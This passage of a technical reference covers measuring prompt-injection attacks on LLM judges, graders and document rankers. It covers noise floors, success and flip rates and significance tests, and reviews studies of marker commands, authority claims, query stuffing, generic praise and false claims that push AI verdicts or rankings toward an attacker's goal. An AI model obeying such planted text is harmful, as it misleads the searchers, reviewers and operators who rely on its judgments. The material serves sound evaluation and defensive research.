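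An attack also makes the target longer and interrupts it with something odd, and either could change the verdict even if the words had no persuasive effect. The tester can check this by inserting neutral text of equal length at the same point, which for the soup recipe might be two sentences about the history of the saucepan. As a precedent in judge testing, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes padding only the rejected answer in each pair to about 1.5 times its length, with instructions to add no new facts or arguments. Irrelevant material can have a large effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), meaningless labels attached to the candidates moved verdicts toward one side by 0.42 for a Gemma judge and 0.49 for a Mistral judge, where a judge that ignored the labels would have scored about zero.

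If the attack is a command, the tester may want a second neutral text that is also a command, such as a request to read carefully and answer in the proper format. This separates the effect of asking for a better verdict from the effect of adding any instruction. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which is not about judges, used this kind of placeholder to check that a reminder's effect did not come merely from its length.

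Repeated runs on identical input measure the noise floor. A judge's verdicts can vary between runs even when its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, is set to zero, though operators often assume they won't. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four commercial judges ten times each at temperature zero on one cloud platform. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of cases, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.9%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

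Two ways of computing a noise floor can give very different numbers. In a pilot with 50 comparisons, Ayyagari found that the verdict changed at least once in ten runs for 20% of the comparisons, but two random runs differed in only 6.4%. The 6.4% is the right figure to compare with the result of a before-and-after test, because that test also compares two runs. The 20% would grow with more runs.

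Most of the noise is in close calls. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, among comparisons whose verdict ever changed, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This can mislead a test that starts from losers, because the judge will have rejected some of them by chance, and some of those will win the next run without an attack. The tester can count these chance wins by running the clean material again after choosing the targets. The run with neutral text is also a new run, so it includes chance wins too. Subtracting its wins from the attack's wins therefore removes both chance wins and the effect of length.

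Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. He also warns that a provider may reuse a stored reply when it receives the same input again, which would make the judge look more consistent than it is. Adding a short meaningless string to each prompt prevents this.

### Measures of the change

For case $i$, let $v_i$ be the verdict in the clean run, $v'_i$ the verdict after the attack and $t_i$ the verdict the attacker wants. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Over $n$ attacked cases, the attack success rate is

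$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v'_i = t_i].$$

Papers also use the name for other quantities. In *AttackEval* (2026), it means the share of malicious prompts that get past a filter, whether or not the model behind the filter obeys them. An attack could therefore score 90% without ever changing a verdict.

The flip rate needs a correct answer $y_i$ for each case, such as a human label of "harmful" or "safe":

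$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i = y_i \text{ and } v'_i \neq v_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i = y_i]}.$$

Suppose a safety grader sees 300 harmful replies and labels 280 of them correctly. After the attack, the grader labels 28 of those 280 "safe", so the flip rate is 10%. The calculation excludes the other 20 because the grader got them wrong before the attack. Ayyagari uses "flip rate" for what this reference calls the noise floor, so it helps to check whether a reported flip rate compares clean text with altered text or the same text with itself.

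For a judge that gives marks, let $s_i$ and $s'_i$ be the scores before and after. The mean score change is

$$\overline{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s'_i - s_i).$$

An average doesn't show how a change is spread. If an attack raises the average mark of 100 essays by 0.4, it may have given 40 essays one extra mark each, or five essays eight extra marks each. The difference matters to anyone who uses the marks to pass and fail students. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that a hidden instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by about 0.35, to 7.21, but a conference couldn't work out from that figure alone how many extra papers would have got in.

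The share of cases that cross a decision threshold answers that question directly. With a pass mark of $T$, it is

$$C_T = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i < T \text{ and } s'_i \geq T]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i < T]}.$$

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested paper reviewing with a threshold of 8 out of 10. Among papers that scored below 8 in the clean run, they reported the share whose score rose at all and the share that reached 8. The threshold should be the one the operator uses, since a tester who picks it after seeing the results can make almost any attack look strong or weak.

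### Measuring damage to a ranking

A ranker's operator also wants to know how much worse the results became for the person searching. The usual measure is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten places. Human assessors first grade each document's relevance, for instance from 0 to 3. The calculation adds up the grades of the top ten, dividing each by a number that grows with its position:

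$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $g_i$ is the grade of the document in place $i$. Dividing this by the highest value that any ordering of the same documents could reach gives nDCG@10, so a perfect order scores 1.

For example, a ranker puts three documents with grades of 3, 2 and 0 in the right order in the clean run, and then an attack moves the worst document to the top.

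| Place | Divisor | Clean order | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3.00 | 0 ÷ 1 = 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.585 | 2 ÷ 1.585 = 1.26 | 3 ÷ 1.585 = 1.89 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 ÷ 2 = 0.00 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.00 |
| Total | | 4.26 | 2.89 |

The score falls from 1 to 2.89 ÷ 4.26, or about 0.68. This calculation uses linear gains, meaning the formula uses the grades as they are. A common variant replaces each grade $g$ with $2^g - 1$, which gives more weight to highly relevant documents. That variant would give a score of about 0.67 here. The two versions can differ more on longer lists, so a report should name the one it used.

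A drop in nDCG@10 measures harm to the searcher, which can differ from the attacker's gain. If a soup recipe jumps from eighth place to first over seven pages with the same grade, nDCG@10 doesn't change, although the recipe's owner has gained the top spot. The score also stays the same if a useless page climbs from fortieth place to eleventh, because only the top ten results count. A test of a ranker should therefore also report the target's change in rank.

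### A worked example

Suppose a tester takes 500 pairs of passages and, in each pair, attacks the passage that lost in the clean run. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Target wins | Target loses | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Neutral text of equal length | 15 | 485 | 0 |
| Attack | 140 | 340 | 20 |

An invalid output is one that the operator's software cannot read as a verdict, such as an apology or a paragraph that never names a winner. The attack succeeded in 140 of 500 cases, or 28.0%. If the tester drops the 20 invalid outputs, it succeeded in 140 of 480, or 29.2%. Both rates are legitimate, but the first measures how often the attack succeeds across all attempts, and the second measures how often it succeeds when the judge produces a verdict.

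The effect of an invalid output depends on how the system around the judge handles it. If the software keeps the original order after an error, all 20 invalid outputs become losses for the attacker. If it runs the judge again, some will become wins, and the rate would reach 160 out of 500, or 32%, if all of them did. The best solution is to run the test through the operator's own error handling, so that every case ends in a real outcome.

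Neutral text won 15 cases, or 3.0%, so the attack's effect over the control is 25 percentage points. Reporting only the attack's 28% would slightly overstate its effect in this example. With a noisier judge or closer pairs, neutral text might have won 15%, and the same 28% would then represent an effect of only 13 points.

### Could it be chance?

A tester can compare the attack with the neutral text using the exact McNemar test, which considers only the cases where the two runs gave different results. If the attack had no effect beyond that of the neutral text, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either one. The test calculates the probability of getting a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption.

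With nine such cases, eight of which favour the attack, the probability can be calculated by hand. Nine fair coins can land in 512 ways. One way gives no tails and nine give a single tail, so ten ways give at most one tail. Another ten give at most one head, so the probability of a split at least this uneven is 20 ÷ 512, or about 0.04. If five targets in the invented test won after both texts, then 135 won only after the attack and 10 won only after the neutral text. The probability of a split at least that uneven from fair coins is far below one in a billion.

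Using this test to compare the clean and attacked runs would be a mistake if every target lost in the clean run. No target can do worse than lose, so every change must favour the attacker, even if it is pure noise. The 15 wins for neutral text, two sentences about saucepans, would then look like 15 heads in a row, with a probability of about 0.00006, and the text would be mistaken for a powerful attack. The alternative is to include cases of every kind and count changes in both directions. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this for safety graders and also measured their noise floors.

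Trying many attacks makes a lucky result more likely. If a tester runs twenty useless attacks and accepts any p-value below 0.05, about one should pass by chance. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of the twenty p-values by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. The tester then accepts results in that order, stopping at the first whose adjusted value is not below 0.05.

The McNemar test checks whether there is an effect, and a bootstrap interval estimates how uncertain the size of that effect is. A program draws 500 cases at random from the original 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the success rate, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the invented test, this range is roughly 24% to 32% for the attack's success rate and 21 to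 29 points for its lead over the neutral text.

The program must draw whole cases, keeping together the two verdicts on a pair shown in both orders, or ten passages that answer one query. Drawing them separately would make the interval too narrow. Liu and colleagues had 100 documents for each of their four tasks and resampled within each task when they combined the results. For each task's own rates, they used the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. At that sample size it can extend nearly ten percentage points either side, so they drew no conclusions from small differences between attacks.

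Adding test cases is usually a better use of a limited budget than rerunning the same cases. Ayyagari resampled both the questions and the judge's runs, and found that between two and seven of the nine gaps between adjacent models on a ten-model leaderboard were too small to show which model was better. He traced most of that uncertainty to the limited number of questions. The tester still needs repeated runs to measure the noise floor, but a sixth run adds little once the noise floor is known.

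### Dropped outputs and missing baselines

Published studies often drop invalid outputs, and the effect can be much larger than in the invented example. Yin and colleagues ran 4,096 cases for each combination of model and attack. In one test of a listwise ranker built on Qwen3-32B, only 3,031 outputs were valid, and the attack succeeded in 1,665 of them. They report a 55% success rate with both counts beside it, but the rate is 41% when all 4,096 cases are included. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, also leaves failed, refused and malformed responses out of most of its figures.

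Preventing invalid outputs is better than arguing over how to count them. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs were unreadable because the model repeated itself and ran out of room before it reached a verdict. The failure rate dropped to almost zero when he required the model to fill in a fixed form with an explanation and a verdict. A tester who makes this change should also make it in the deployed judge, so that the test measures the system people use.

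A missing baseline is a worse fault, because a reader can't correct for it. *LongPIBench* sets a good example by including a no-attack column, which gives the share of unaltered documents for which the model did what the attacker would have wanted anyway. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the three tasks that involve judging. The plain instruction asks for the desired verdict, and the claim of authority is worded as if it came from someone like a conference organiser or a senior engineer.

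| Task | Attacker's goal | No attack | Plain instruction | Claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | A rating of 8 or 9 out of 9 | 2% | 48% | 82% |
| CV screening | A place on the shortlist | 5% | 12% | 76% |
| Code review | Approval of the change | 27% | 27% | 89% |

GPT-4o approved 27% of the code changes with or without the plain instruction, so the instruction did not raise the approval rate. Without the column for no attack, it would seem to have succeeded in more than a quarter of reviews. The claim of authority did work, and it still works on recent models. Averaged over all four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time on GPT-5.6, against 8% with no attack, and 98% of the time on Qwen3.5-9B, against 10%.

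A baseline is valid for only one version of the judge. When Liu and colleagues added a defensive instruction to the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B, its approval rate for untouched code changes rose from 13% to 29%. So the tester needs a new clean run after every change to the system, including changes meant to make it safer. Human scores can't replace that run. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that models gave papers much higher scores than human reviewers did even with no injection, so a comparison with the human scores would have wrongly attributed that difference to the attack.

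### When two success rates can be compared

A tester who finds a 28% success rate will want to compare it with the 40% reported in another paper. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such comparisons are often meaningless. They say a comparison needs conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare, and measurement validity, which means that each rate is a good estimate of its quantity. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

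Their examples are jailbreaks, and the main one concerns the number of tries. A 2023 study reported that its new method, which varied the settings a model uses to pick its words, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for the gradient search GCG. But GCG got one reply per request, while the new method got 392, eight from each of 49 settings, and the study scored the most promising one. By the previous section's formula for repeated tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per reply would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method is better.

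Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about 50 tries, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges to decide what counted as success, so 83% and 88% are not exactly comparable. But the original comparison had given its unaltered requests only one try each, and the resulting 31% success rate was far too weak a baseline. Likewise, in a test of a judge, if the attacker gets the best of twenty wordings, the neutral text should also get twenty versions.

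Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed that changing the number of replies each attack can produce can reverse a ranking of attacks. On the open model Vicuna-7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in layers of fiction by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could produce up to 25 replies and the fiction attack only one. When both had at most five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack's parallel searches from five to one, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the number of replies.

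Repeating an attack can also lower its reported success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that some studies rerun an attack to check that it works reliably. As the number of checks rises from one to ten, the reported rate can drop sharply, because prompts that succeeded once by luck no longer count. So "ten runs" might mean that one success in ten was enough, or that the attack had to keep working. *BrowseSafe++* avoids some of this confusion by reporting success on the first attempt separately from success on any attempt.

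Success rates for different goals are also hard to compare. Raising an essay's score by one mark is easier than raising it from a fail to a distinction, and winning one pairwise comparison is easier than ranking first among a hundred documents. Even goals with the same label may differ. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities, for which a study had reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. Only one request clearly broke the company's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were harmless, so a model could answer those two without doing anything wrong.

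How valid the measurement is depends heavily on who or what decides that an attack succeeded. For a ranker, a program can usually check whether the attacker's page came first, but for a jailbreak, a second judge has to read the reply. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when success was judged by a check for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when it was judged by a language model with detailed criteria. They read 50 of the replies from Vicuna-7B and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

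Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the rate that a study will report on average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the second judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose that two systems both have a true rate of 50%. If the second judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system's replies, the study will report 46%. If it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the other system's replies, the study will report 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its overall accuracy gives no warning of the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

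## Tests on document rankers

Most of the evidence about planted commands in rankers comes from two studies that use the same two attack texts. Qian and colleagues wrote the texts and presented their results in November 2025. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiments for SIGIR 2026, an information retrieval conference, and also tested more models and measured the damage to full rankings.

Both texts rely on a marker, an unusual string that the attacker adds to the passage they want to promote. The task-replacement text instructs the ranker to name the passage that contains the marker, and the criterion-replacement text declares that passage the most relevant one, whatever else it contains. For task replacement, the attacker has to guess the output format, because an instruction to reply with one letter doesn't suit a ranker that has to output a whole list. Criterion replacement mentions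 no format, and Qian and colleagues consider it the more practical threat.

### Two attacks on eight rankers

The passages came from the web-search test sets TREC 2019 and TREC 2020. Pairwise rankers received two passages with different relevance grades, in both orders. Setwise and listwise rankers received four passages. Each combination of ranker, way of judging and attack had up to 4,096 cases. An attack succeeded if the planted passage became the ranker's top choice.

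The table gives success rates on TREC 2019 in percent, with the original result before the slash and the repeat by Yin and colleagues after it.

| Ranker | Pairwise, task | Pairwise, criterion | Setwise, task | Setwise, criterion | Listwise, task | Listwise, criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 100 | 3 / 3 | 92 / 73 | 69 / 71 | 16 / 30 | 29 / 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 / 96 | 27 / 8 | 72 / 87 | 62 / 84 | 20 / 22 | 29 / 38 |
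| Qwen3-14B | 85 / 90 | 98 / 98 | 91 / 89 | 97 / 97 | 49 / 43 | 93 / 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99 / 96 | 95 / 95 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 96 | 52 / 55 | 98 / 97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 / 96 | 92 / 92 | 96 / 94 | 91 / 89 | 45 / 55 | 96 / 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 / 99 | 71 / 71 | 98 / 95 | 91 / 91 | 95 / 93 | 98 / 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 79 / 55 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 | 59 / 40 | 100 / 100 |

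Not every attack worked on every model. In the original study, criterion replacement flipped 26.78% of Qwen3-8B's pairwise verdicts but only 3.05% of Qwen3-1.7B's. Neither paper reports a control with neutral text, so the 3.05% may be noise. But task replacement worked on both models in more than 90% of pairs, so an attacker who tried both texts would have succeeded against every ranker in the table.

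Qian and colleagues name GPT-4.1 among the most vulnerable models, but the only OpenAI model in their results is the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Their listwise rates for Gemma-3-27B are based on only 256 valid outputs for task replacement and 293 for criterion replacement, but the repeat obtained more than 3,800 valid outputs for each attack and found nearly the same rates.

The pairwise results differed by about two percentage points on average between the studies, and the setwise results by three to six. The largest disagreement, about ten points, was in listwise task replacement. Yin and colleagues traced it to an error in the original attack text that made rankers produce invalid outputs, and they corrected the text after contacting the original researchers. Because the corrected text no longer matched the pairwise and setwise versions, they left listwise task replacement out of most later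 comparisons. The corrected figures still exclude many invalid outputs. Counting all 4,096 cases lowers Llama-3.3-70B's figure from 55% to 39%.

The two papers also differ on which passage was attacked. According to the original appendix, the attack went into the passage with the lower human grade. Yin and colleagues, who worked from the released code, say it went into a passage the ranker had rejected in the clean run. For a good ranker, these will usually be the same passage. But a poor ranker sometimes prefers the lower-graded passage without any attack, and under the appendix's description that would count as a successful attack.

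### Are larger models easier to fool?

Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. To check this, Yin and colleagues tested several sizes of Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In Gemma-3, pairwise task replacement succeeded 16% of the time with 1 billion parameters, 61% with 4 billion, 96% with 12 billion and 99% with 27 billion. The success rate did not rise this way in Qwen3, where the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, more often than against any larger one.

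Criterion replacement on sets of four fits the claim best. Its success rate rose from 37% to 96% across the Qwen3 sizes and from 0.4% to 91% across the Gemma-3 sizes. In pairs, the same attack had erratic results. It succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-0.6B, 3% against Qwen3-1.7B and 98% against Qwen3-14B, and it was less successful against Gemma-3-27B than against Gemma-3-12B.

A plausible explanation for the general trend is that the ranker has to understand the planted text to obey it. Attacks on Gemma-3-1B had low success rates, probably because the model is poor at following instructions rather than because it is robust. In a full ranking test without any attack, it scored 0.233 on nDCG@10, less than half of BM25's 0.506, and Yin and colleagues say that it failed to produce valid output.

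A small trial on real web pages went against the claim about model size. Qian and colleagues took ten queries, most of them on trending topics, and collected Google's top ten pages for each. They then added an attack to the end of the page the ranker had placed last. They use an older name for the attack, but it seems to be criterion replacement. Averaged over eleven wordings of the ranking prompt, the page rose 3.5 places out of a possible nine with Llama-3-8B, but only 1.5 with Llama-3-70B. The trial is too small to settle much, and the larger model's averages are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests they cover only eight of the ten queries.

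### Damage to a full ranking

Yin and colleagues ran a full ranking test on TREC 2019 because a high success rate on sets of four doesn't show how much worse a search engine's results would become. BM25 retrieved candidates for each query, and the language model reordered the top 100 with setwise heapsort, four passages at a time. In the attacked runs, the researchers planted text in every candidate that human assessors had graded as irrelevant. They tested each ranker against both attacks, placing the text at the front and at the end of the passage.

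Mean nDCG@10 fell from 0.6584 to 0.2947, a loss of 55%. The paper states that this average excludes Gemma-3-1B, but the figures match the average of all fifteen models in its table, including Gemma-3-1B and two Flan-T5 models that the attacks did not harm. Without those three, the mean falls from 0.691 to 0.235, a loss of 66%.

The next table shows each model's average score across the four attacked runs. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the loss as a fraction of the clean score.

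| Ranker | Clean nDCG@10 | Attacked | Loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 | 0.249 | 0.301 | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.622 | 0.299 | 0.323 | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.256 | 0.462 | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.193 | 0.553 | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.244 | 0.472 | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.737 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 80% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.233 | 0.234 | none | none |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.673 | 0.406 | 0.267 | 40% |
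| Gemma-3-12B | 0.724 | 0.161 | 0.563 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.173 | 0.547 | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.660 | 0.259 | 0.401 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.695 | 0.285 | 0.410 | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.144 | 0.585 | 80% |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.660 | 0.670 | none | none |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.700 | none | none |

Yin and colleagues compare absolute losses and conclude that better rankers lose more. Part of that is inevitable, since a ranker that starts at 0.73 can lose more than one that starts at 0.55. The differences shrink when losses are measured relative to the starting score, and Qwen3-0.6B then does slightly worse than Qwen3-1.7B. But larger models still tend to lose more, and a higher starting score can't explain why some of them end up with lower scores than smaller models. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, fell to 0.144, well below the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

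The twelve rankers whose performance dropped had four attacked runs each. In 47 of those 48 runs, they performed worse than BM25, so using BM25 without the language model would have given better results.

An ordinary attacker could not cause this much damage, because it requires knowing which candidates are irrelevant and being able to edit all of them. Yin and colleagues themselves call the setting unrealistic. Qian and colleagues used the same setting for their most dramatic result, in which Llama-3-70B's score fell from 0.698 to 0.019 on TREC 2020. Neither study measured how far an attacker who controls only one page could raise it among 100 candidates.

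The success rates on sets of four can be used to estimate roughly how often a page at the bottom of a 100-document heap would reach the top. If each comparison involves a parent and three children, the page must win four comparisons. If it wins each with probability $p$, and the comparisons are independent, it comes first with probability $p^4$. For criterion replacement, that gives 87% with Qwen3-14B, 49% with Qwen3-8B and 2% with Gemma-3-4B. Real comparisons are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation suggests that one page could do well against the stronger rankers without help from other pages.

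### Front or end of the passage

When Qian and colleagues moved criterion replacement from the end of the passage to the front, its success rate against Qwen3-32B in pairwise comparisons fell from 95% to 59%. This contradicts their description of the weakness as "position-agnostic", which they gave after testing four models. Yin and colleagues found almost the same drop, although most other pairwise results barely changed.

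In sets of four, attacks usually worked better at the end of the passage. The advantage was about 20 percentage points for criterion replacement on most Qwen3 models and 10 to 20 points for task replacement on Gemma-3. In the full ranking test, text at the end did more harm to 14 of the 15 models. The paper reports an average gap of 0.111 in nDCG@10 for those 14, but the average across all 15 is 0.100.

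An attack's effect could depend heavily on where its text was placed. Task replacement cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.695 to 0.162 when the text came at the end, but only to 0.517 when it came at the front. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the exception, as criterion replacement hurt it much more when the text came at the front. A tester who tries only one position could therefore miss the worse result.

### Why Flan-T5 resisted

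Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the whole input, with each token able to use the text both before and after it, and its decoder then generates the answer. Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama are decoder-only models, in which each token can use only earlier text.

Yin and colleagues report average attack success rates of 3.2% against Flan-T5-Large (0.8 billion parameters) and 3.3% against Flan-T5-XL (3 billion). These averages exclude the listwise attacks, all of which have a success rate of zero in their table. Flan-T5 failed to produce a valid list with or without an attack, so the zeros are not evidence of resistance.

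The averages for the other models include listwise results, which were often low, so the published comparison understates Flan-T5's lead. The table below shows averages recalculated from the eight pairwise and setwise results that all the models have.

| Model | Parameters | Average success rate, pairwise and setwise |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.8 billion | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | 7.3% |
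| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 70.2% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 billion | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 56.4% |

Unlike Gemma-3-1B, Flan-T5 ranks well. Flan-T5-XL's clean score of 0.695 equals Llama-3.1-8B's, so poor ranking ability doesn't explain its resistance. Yin and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 gives less weight to instructions near the end of the prompt because it reads in both directions. They also suggest that its early training, which involved filling gaps in text, made it better at detecting material that doesn't fit. They tested neither idea. Flan-T5 was the only encoder-decoder family in the study, and it is older than the other models and was trained differently, so the experiment can't show that the architecture caused the resistance.

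A mixture-of-experts design did not protect against the attacks. Models with this design use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion, and attacks on it succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 84% for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters.

### Document length and subject

Yin and colleagues also ran the attacks on biomedical papers, arguments, scientific claims and encyclopedia entries. Models that were easy to fool on TREC web search passages were usually easy to fool on these collections too, with a correlation of 0.97 between the average attack success rates.

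The attacks worked best on DBpedia, whose entries average 50 words. They worked less well on the argument collection Touché-2020, whose documents average 292 words, than on TREC-COVID, whose documents average 161. Yin and colleagues suggest that a longer document dilutes the planted text. However, the attacks worked less well on SciFact than on Touché-2020, even though SciFact's documents are shorter. They attribute this to SciFact having only two grades of relevance. The collections differ in subject, length and grading, so neither explanation is certain. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with much longer documents, so an operator shouldn't rely on long documents for protection.

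Attacks succeeded most often on DBpedia, but rankings there lost less nDCG@10 than on TREC 2019. The two measures can differ because a success on a set of four counts the same whether the planted passage displaces an excellent answer or a mediocre one. Yin and colleagues link the difference to larger drops among stronger rankers. If rankers also start with lower scores on DBpedia, they have a smaller score to lose, so comparing relative losses would be fairer.

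### Promotion without a command

These experiments all used commands, and none covered pointwise rankers. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested four pointwise rankers with attacks that contained no commands. They inserted the search query, or just its keywords, into random passages on other subjects and into passages of scrambled words. In a separate attack, they inserted random sentences into passages that answered the query. The rankers scored each altered passage alongside the top 100 passages retrieved by BM25.

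The table shows how often the altered passage came first and how often it reached the top five, in percent.

| Ranker | Query once, in a random passage | Query three times, in a random passage | Random sentence at the end of a good passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 6.8 / 92.6 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 16.7 / 96.9 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 1.4 / 88.0 |
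| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 14.2 / 97.3 |

An unrelated passage with the query pasted in three times reached the top five in about half of cases. Scrambled words worked better than real passages against three of the four rankers. MonoT5 and RankT5 derive from T5, the same encoder-decoder family as Flan-T5, so Flan-T5's resistance to marker commands is no reason to expect encoder-decoder rankers to resist manipulation in general.

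Tamber and Lin found that the effect of pasting the query into a passage varied widely by dataset. When they pasted it once at the start of a random passage, MonoT5-large ranked that passage first for about 4% of TREC 2019 queries, 85% of SciFact queries and 99% of Climate-FEVER queries. SciFact and Climate-FEVER queries are claims, such as a statement about the climate. A passage with one pasted in therefore states the claim outright, which may be why the attack works so well on these datasets.

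The results of the sentence attack are harder to interpret because a passage that answers the query still answers it after someone adds an irrelevant sentence. Ranking such a passage in the top five is therefore at most a minor mistake. The first-place figures are more surprising, since RankT5 sometimes ranked the altered passage above the clean original.

Tamber and Lin also had GPT-4o grade passages from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning perfectly relevant. Pasting the query into an unrelated passage almost never fooled it. But when a good passage began with a random sentence, GPT-4o still gave it a 3 in 53% of cases and at least a 2 in 98%. The grading instructions allow a 2 for an answer hidden among extraneous text, so only the 3s are clear errors.

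The test closest to a website owner's situation used passages that were already fairly relevant. Adding the query once at the start moved passages that MonoT5-large had ranked fifth to first place 71% of the time. Among passages that GPT-4o had graded 2, the addition raised the grade to 3 in 46% of cases and lowered it in about 6%. If the owner of the soup recipe adds "how long do cooked lentils keep" as a heading, it looks like ordinary web writing and contains no commands for a filter to detect.

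Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, added one sentence of generic praise, with no product facts or instructions, to reviews of the product that a language-model ranker had placed last. Across 20 product categories and on both rankers tested, the product rose steadily in the ranking as the share of altered reviews grew. Such praise is hard to spot because only about 20% of the genuine review text in the study's sample described any concrete feature of a product. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, automated a related approach by training a language model to write fluent sentences that raise a document's rank. They report that the sentences also work on language-model rankers not used in the training.

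An attacker who can influence the order of the candidates may not need adversarial text. *Ranked by Position* (2026) found that reordering alone could raise the rank of irrelevant items in listwise recommenders, and that the success rate grew with the number of orders tried. Pointwise scoring was immune because it puts each item in a separate prompt.

### Rankers built on newer models

The models in the marker experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published repeats on 2026 models. The nearest substitute is *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* by Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), which tested two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2026 model Claude Sonnet 5. The models wrote ranked shortlists, such as the top five hotels in a city, from a fixed set of web pages. An attacking model edited one page and had up to 20 tries to move a chosen business to first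 place. The pages were already in the prompt, so the test did not cover whether an attacker could get a planted page retrieved, which *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) investigates.

Caville and colleagues used better controls than the marker studies did. They generated 160 recommendations from the unedited pages, and the chosen business never came first. They then tested 23 editing techniques on two queries with each model. The attacks put the business first in 61% of trials on Haiku and 26% on Sonnet. No attack on Sonnet succeeded on the first try.

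Among edits to the visible text, false claims and invented rankings moved a page to first place in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions to the model did so in 2 of 12. The difference was greatest with Sonnet, where claims in the visible text scored 0.92 and instructions 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (a rise through the whole list). Sonnet sometimes flagged a planted instruction and named the page it came from.

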